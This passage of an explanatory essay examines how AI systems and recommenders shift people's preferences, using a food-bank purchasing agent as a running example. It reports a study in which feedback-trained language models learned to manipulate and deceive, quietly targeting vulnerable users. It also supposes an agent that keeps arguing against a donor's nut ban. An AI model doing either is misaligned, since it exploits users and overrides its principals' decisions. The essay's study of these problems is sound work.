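The strongest evidence of the incentive comes from simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them while behaving properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in an average score.

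Experiments show that using a service can change what people ask for next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to five minutes of text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Among the 944 people analysed, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said afterwards that they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

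The shift also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. They found the chatbot no more empathetic or enjoyable than people in the human groups found the strangers, although they were somewhat more satisfied. Disappointment with strangers may explain part of the gap, because people who chose and got a human received less support than they had expected.

A longer trial with OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People could choose both an AI and a human to discuss personal matters with. The share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Shi and colleagues assigned the conversation topics at random. Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal matters and fell by 1.2 among those who discussed impersonal ones. Every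 group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show how preferences would have changed in a month without it, but the difference between topics is hard to explain unless the conversations affected people's preferences. The researchers measured whom people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

An algorithm's effects on people can persist after it is switched off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not move them back, partly because users kept following the activist accounts they had found through it. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms also found little effect from switching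 an algorithm off, but Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that they couldn't show whether early exposure had already shaped people's views. Pausing the food bank's agent for a month would likewise be a poor test of whether it shapes needs, because its earlier effects could persist through the pause.

Conversation doesn't always change people's minds. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a motion with a standard chatbot moved only 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than people who read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbots' stated positions moved by 1.2 points. But debating a motion is quite unlike relying on a service for months, which is closer to how people use a purchasing agent.

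### Which influence is acceptable

Any service changes what people want. A family that tries lentils because they were in the box may go on to buy them, and nobody would call that manipulation. Some AI systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to change people. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable", and that ParetoUD is so conservative that it would often recommend doing nothing. But an agent that buys food affects people even when it does nothing, so the task is to decide which kinds of influence to allow. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, mainly because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias.

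One test asks what people would have wanted if the agent had not acted. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues estimate this by simulating how users' tastes would develop if the system showed them random items. They then measure

D = Σ (value by the preferences people now have − value by the preferences they would have had)

In the year of tins, people rate each of the last 275 days at 0.80, but they would have rated them at 0.50 without the agent's influence. D is therefore 275 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 82.5 units. An agent that bought fresh food and changed nobody's tastes would have a D of zero. In the paper's simulation, a recommender that planned for the long term did 35% worse on this kind of measure than a short-sighted recommender, which in turn did 40% worse than one with a penalty for shifting preferences.

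This test depends on a believable estimate of what would happen without the agent. If the food bank had no agent, a manager would choose the food, and those choices would shape tastes too. The measure also counts good influence against the agent. If the agent sent out recipes and families came to love cabbage, D would rise.

Another approach compares the agent's influence with that of a process people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls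 had, and the travel conversations didn't. But the polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, and the conversations with models did not. Hewitt and colleagues warn that matching results don't prove that people changed their minds for similar reasons.

A third test is whether people stand by the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs in real conversations that an AI has distorted someone's values, excludes cases where the user has thought an idea over and feels that the new view is truly their own. It also excludes cases where the AI helped someone put into words a value they already held. Under a similar constraint from Kanwal and Tran, a policy is acceptable only if the person, looking back at the end, has few regrets. Bob the believer would have none, so this constraint alone would allow his conversion. They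 therefore combine it with others, including limits, which someone still has to set, on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs and on how much conflict it may create between short-term wants and deeper values.

It also matters whether people can change back. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI delegate may pursue a person's stated objective while making it harder for them to revise it. By this standard, an agent that let the food bank's account with B lapse and signed a long contract with A would do harm even if everyone currently liked tins.

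Tests can also check whether an agent respects people's values even when they are inconvenient. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) presents assistants with simulated users who have an odd priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, and face a decision in which honouring it means giving up something conventionally valued, such as money. The food bank could similarly check whether its agent keeps arguing in its reports against the donor's ban on nuts because the ban raises prices.

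The food bank could run the first test by having the manager choose the food at one collection point, including a regular share from B, while the agent chooses it for the others. The food bank would have to assign families to collection points at random and start before the agent had been buying for long. If families at the manager's point asked for fresh food much more often than the rest, the agent's purchases probably caused the low demand elsewhere.
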